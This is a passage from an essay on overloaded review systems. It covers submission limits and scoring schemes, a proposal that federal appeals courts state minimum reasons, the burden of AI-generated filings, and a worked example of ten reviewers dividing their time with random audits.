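Nobody has tried the scheme, but Naito simulated it by running a model 100,000 times with growth rates and other values drawn from assumed ranges. Demand typically exceeded capacity after five years if an office only strengthened its review staff, and after eight years with the full scheme. The gain depends on how long applicants take to find ways around the score. If they do so within about six years, the scheme outlasts extra staffing in fewer than half of the runs. Naito thinks they might need only one or two years.

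The limit on submissions per person, which the preprint server arXiv introduced in 2026 at two a month, is the more durable part. In the model, this limit is enough to keep the load within capacity for all 30 years if submissions do not become harder to review. But people who may submit only twice a month have a reason to put more into each submission.

Waiting is also unfair, because it is hardest on people who are disabled, live far from an office or cannot take time off, while a company can hire others to wait. If an application is worth $10,000 and the person waiting earns $30 an hour, the base time would have to exceed 166 hours to deter the company from a submission at twice the threshold. Naito does not recommend waiting rooms and hopes someone will find a better mechanism. Journals and private platforms could start with the submission limits, the score and the cap. Limiting how many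 cases a person may bring to court would be much harder to justify, because access to the courts is a right.

Counting features also cannot direct reviewers to the items that matter most, because a one-line change to a widely used program would get the lowest possible score. The scheme could protect reviewers' time, but they would still need another way to decide how to use it.

### A minimum of reasons

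None of these remedies guarantees anything to an item on the short track. McAlister proposes a guarantee for federal appeals, under which Congress would require every decision on the merits to identify the issues, explain the relevant law and apply it to the key facts. A court could skip this only after making a specific and detailed finding that the appeal was frivolous, and the judiciary would count and publish those findings. An unusually high count in one circuit might indicate bias. A rule like this would also prohibit the kind of default dismissal that the immigration appeals board nearly adopted.

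McAlister's best argument is that the courts can no longer use rising filings as an excuse. Some circuits already explain their decisions to unrepresented people at length, so the others could presumably do more. Meeting the minimum also takes little writing, since the ruling against Chandra Padgett comes close in a few sentences.

A rough estimate supports this. By the official count, about 2,700 merits decisions in fiscal year 2017 gave no reasons. At half an hour each, explaining them would have taken 1,350 hours, or about eight hours a year for each judgeship. The official count is too low because it leaves out rulings that merely adopt the district court's reasons. But even 10,000 extra explanations would take about 30 hours a year for each judgeship.

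McAlister acknowledges the objection that hurried explanations could produce "junk" precedent, as courts copy the same inaccurate summary of the law from one unpublished decision to the next. McAlister would let courts rely only on published decisions for the law. If no published decision fits, the new case probably deserves one.

AI-generated filings are a harder problem because a brief with 30 irrelevant arguments could force a judge to spend hours identifying and answering each one, which is the burden Justice Griffin described. A workable rule would have to let the judge dismiss arguments in groups, for instance by explaining that 27 of them concern an order nobody appealed. The appellant could still check that explanation.

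Written reasons also don't show that anyone read the file, since a staff attorney or an AI system can write them. McAlister's proposed reporting rules would help by having courts publish how many cases staff mainly handled, along with decision length and the rates of argument and publication, broken down by whether the appellant had a lawyer. Outsiders could then see which groups get the least attention without collecting thousands of decisions by hand.

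### How ten reviewers might divide a day

A team that cannot hire, refuse items or get better evidence must still decide how to divide its 3,600 minutes. The allocation below gives every item a short reading and reserves some time to find out what those readings miss.

| Use of time | Items | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 240 | 1 | 240 |
| Full review of the items that look riskiest | 60 | 30 | 1,800 |
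| Short review of the others, with a line on what the reviewer examined | 180 | 6 | 1,080 |
| Second, full review of short-track items chosen at random | 12 | 30 | 360 |
| Comparing the two results and searching for copies of any error | – | – | 120 |
| **Total** | | | **3,600** |

Every item on the short track has a one in 15 chance of a full review, whoever produced it. A newcomer or an AI system with no record therefore gets some careful reading even if the screener always sends its work to the short track.

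The random reviews and the follow-up take 480 minutes. Moving an item from the short track to the full track takes 24 extra minutes, so the team could have used that time to fully review the 20 next-riskiest items. To compare the two uses of the time, suppose the 240 items contain 12 serious errors, with six in the 60 riskiest items, one in the next 20, and five in the rest. A full review catches 90 percent of errors and a short one catches 40 percent.

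If the team spent all its time on the riskiest items, it would miss 3.7 errors a day on average. With the random reviews, it misses about 4.0, even counting the few errors those reviews catch, so it misses about three more serious errors every two weeks.

In return, the team can tell when its screening stops working. In the situation above, the random reviews find about one missed error a week. If the company switched to a new AI model that put 30 serious errors a day into items that look routine, the full track would look the same, but the random reviews would find five or six a week, and the reviewers could search for others like them.

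If intake rises by 60 items a day, screening them and giving each a short review will take another 420 minutes daily. The random reviews will be the easiest work to cut, because no queue grows when they stop.
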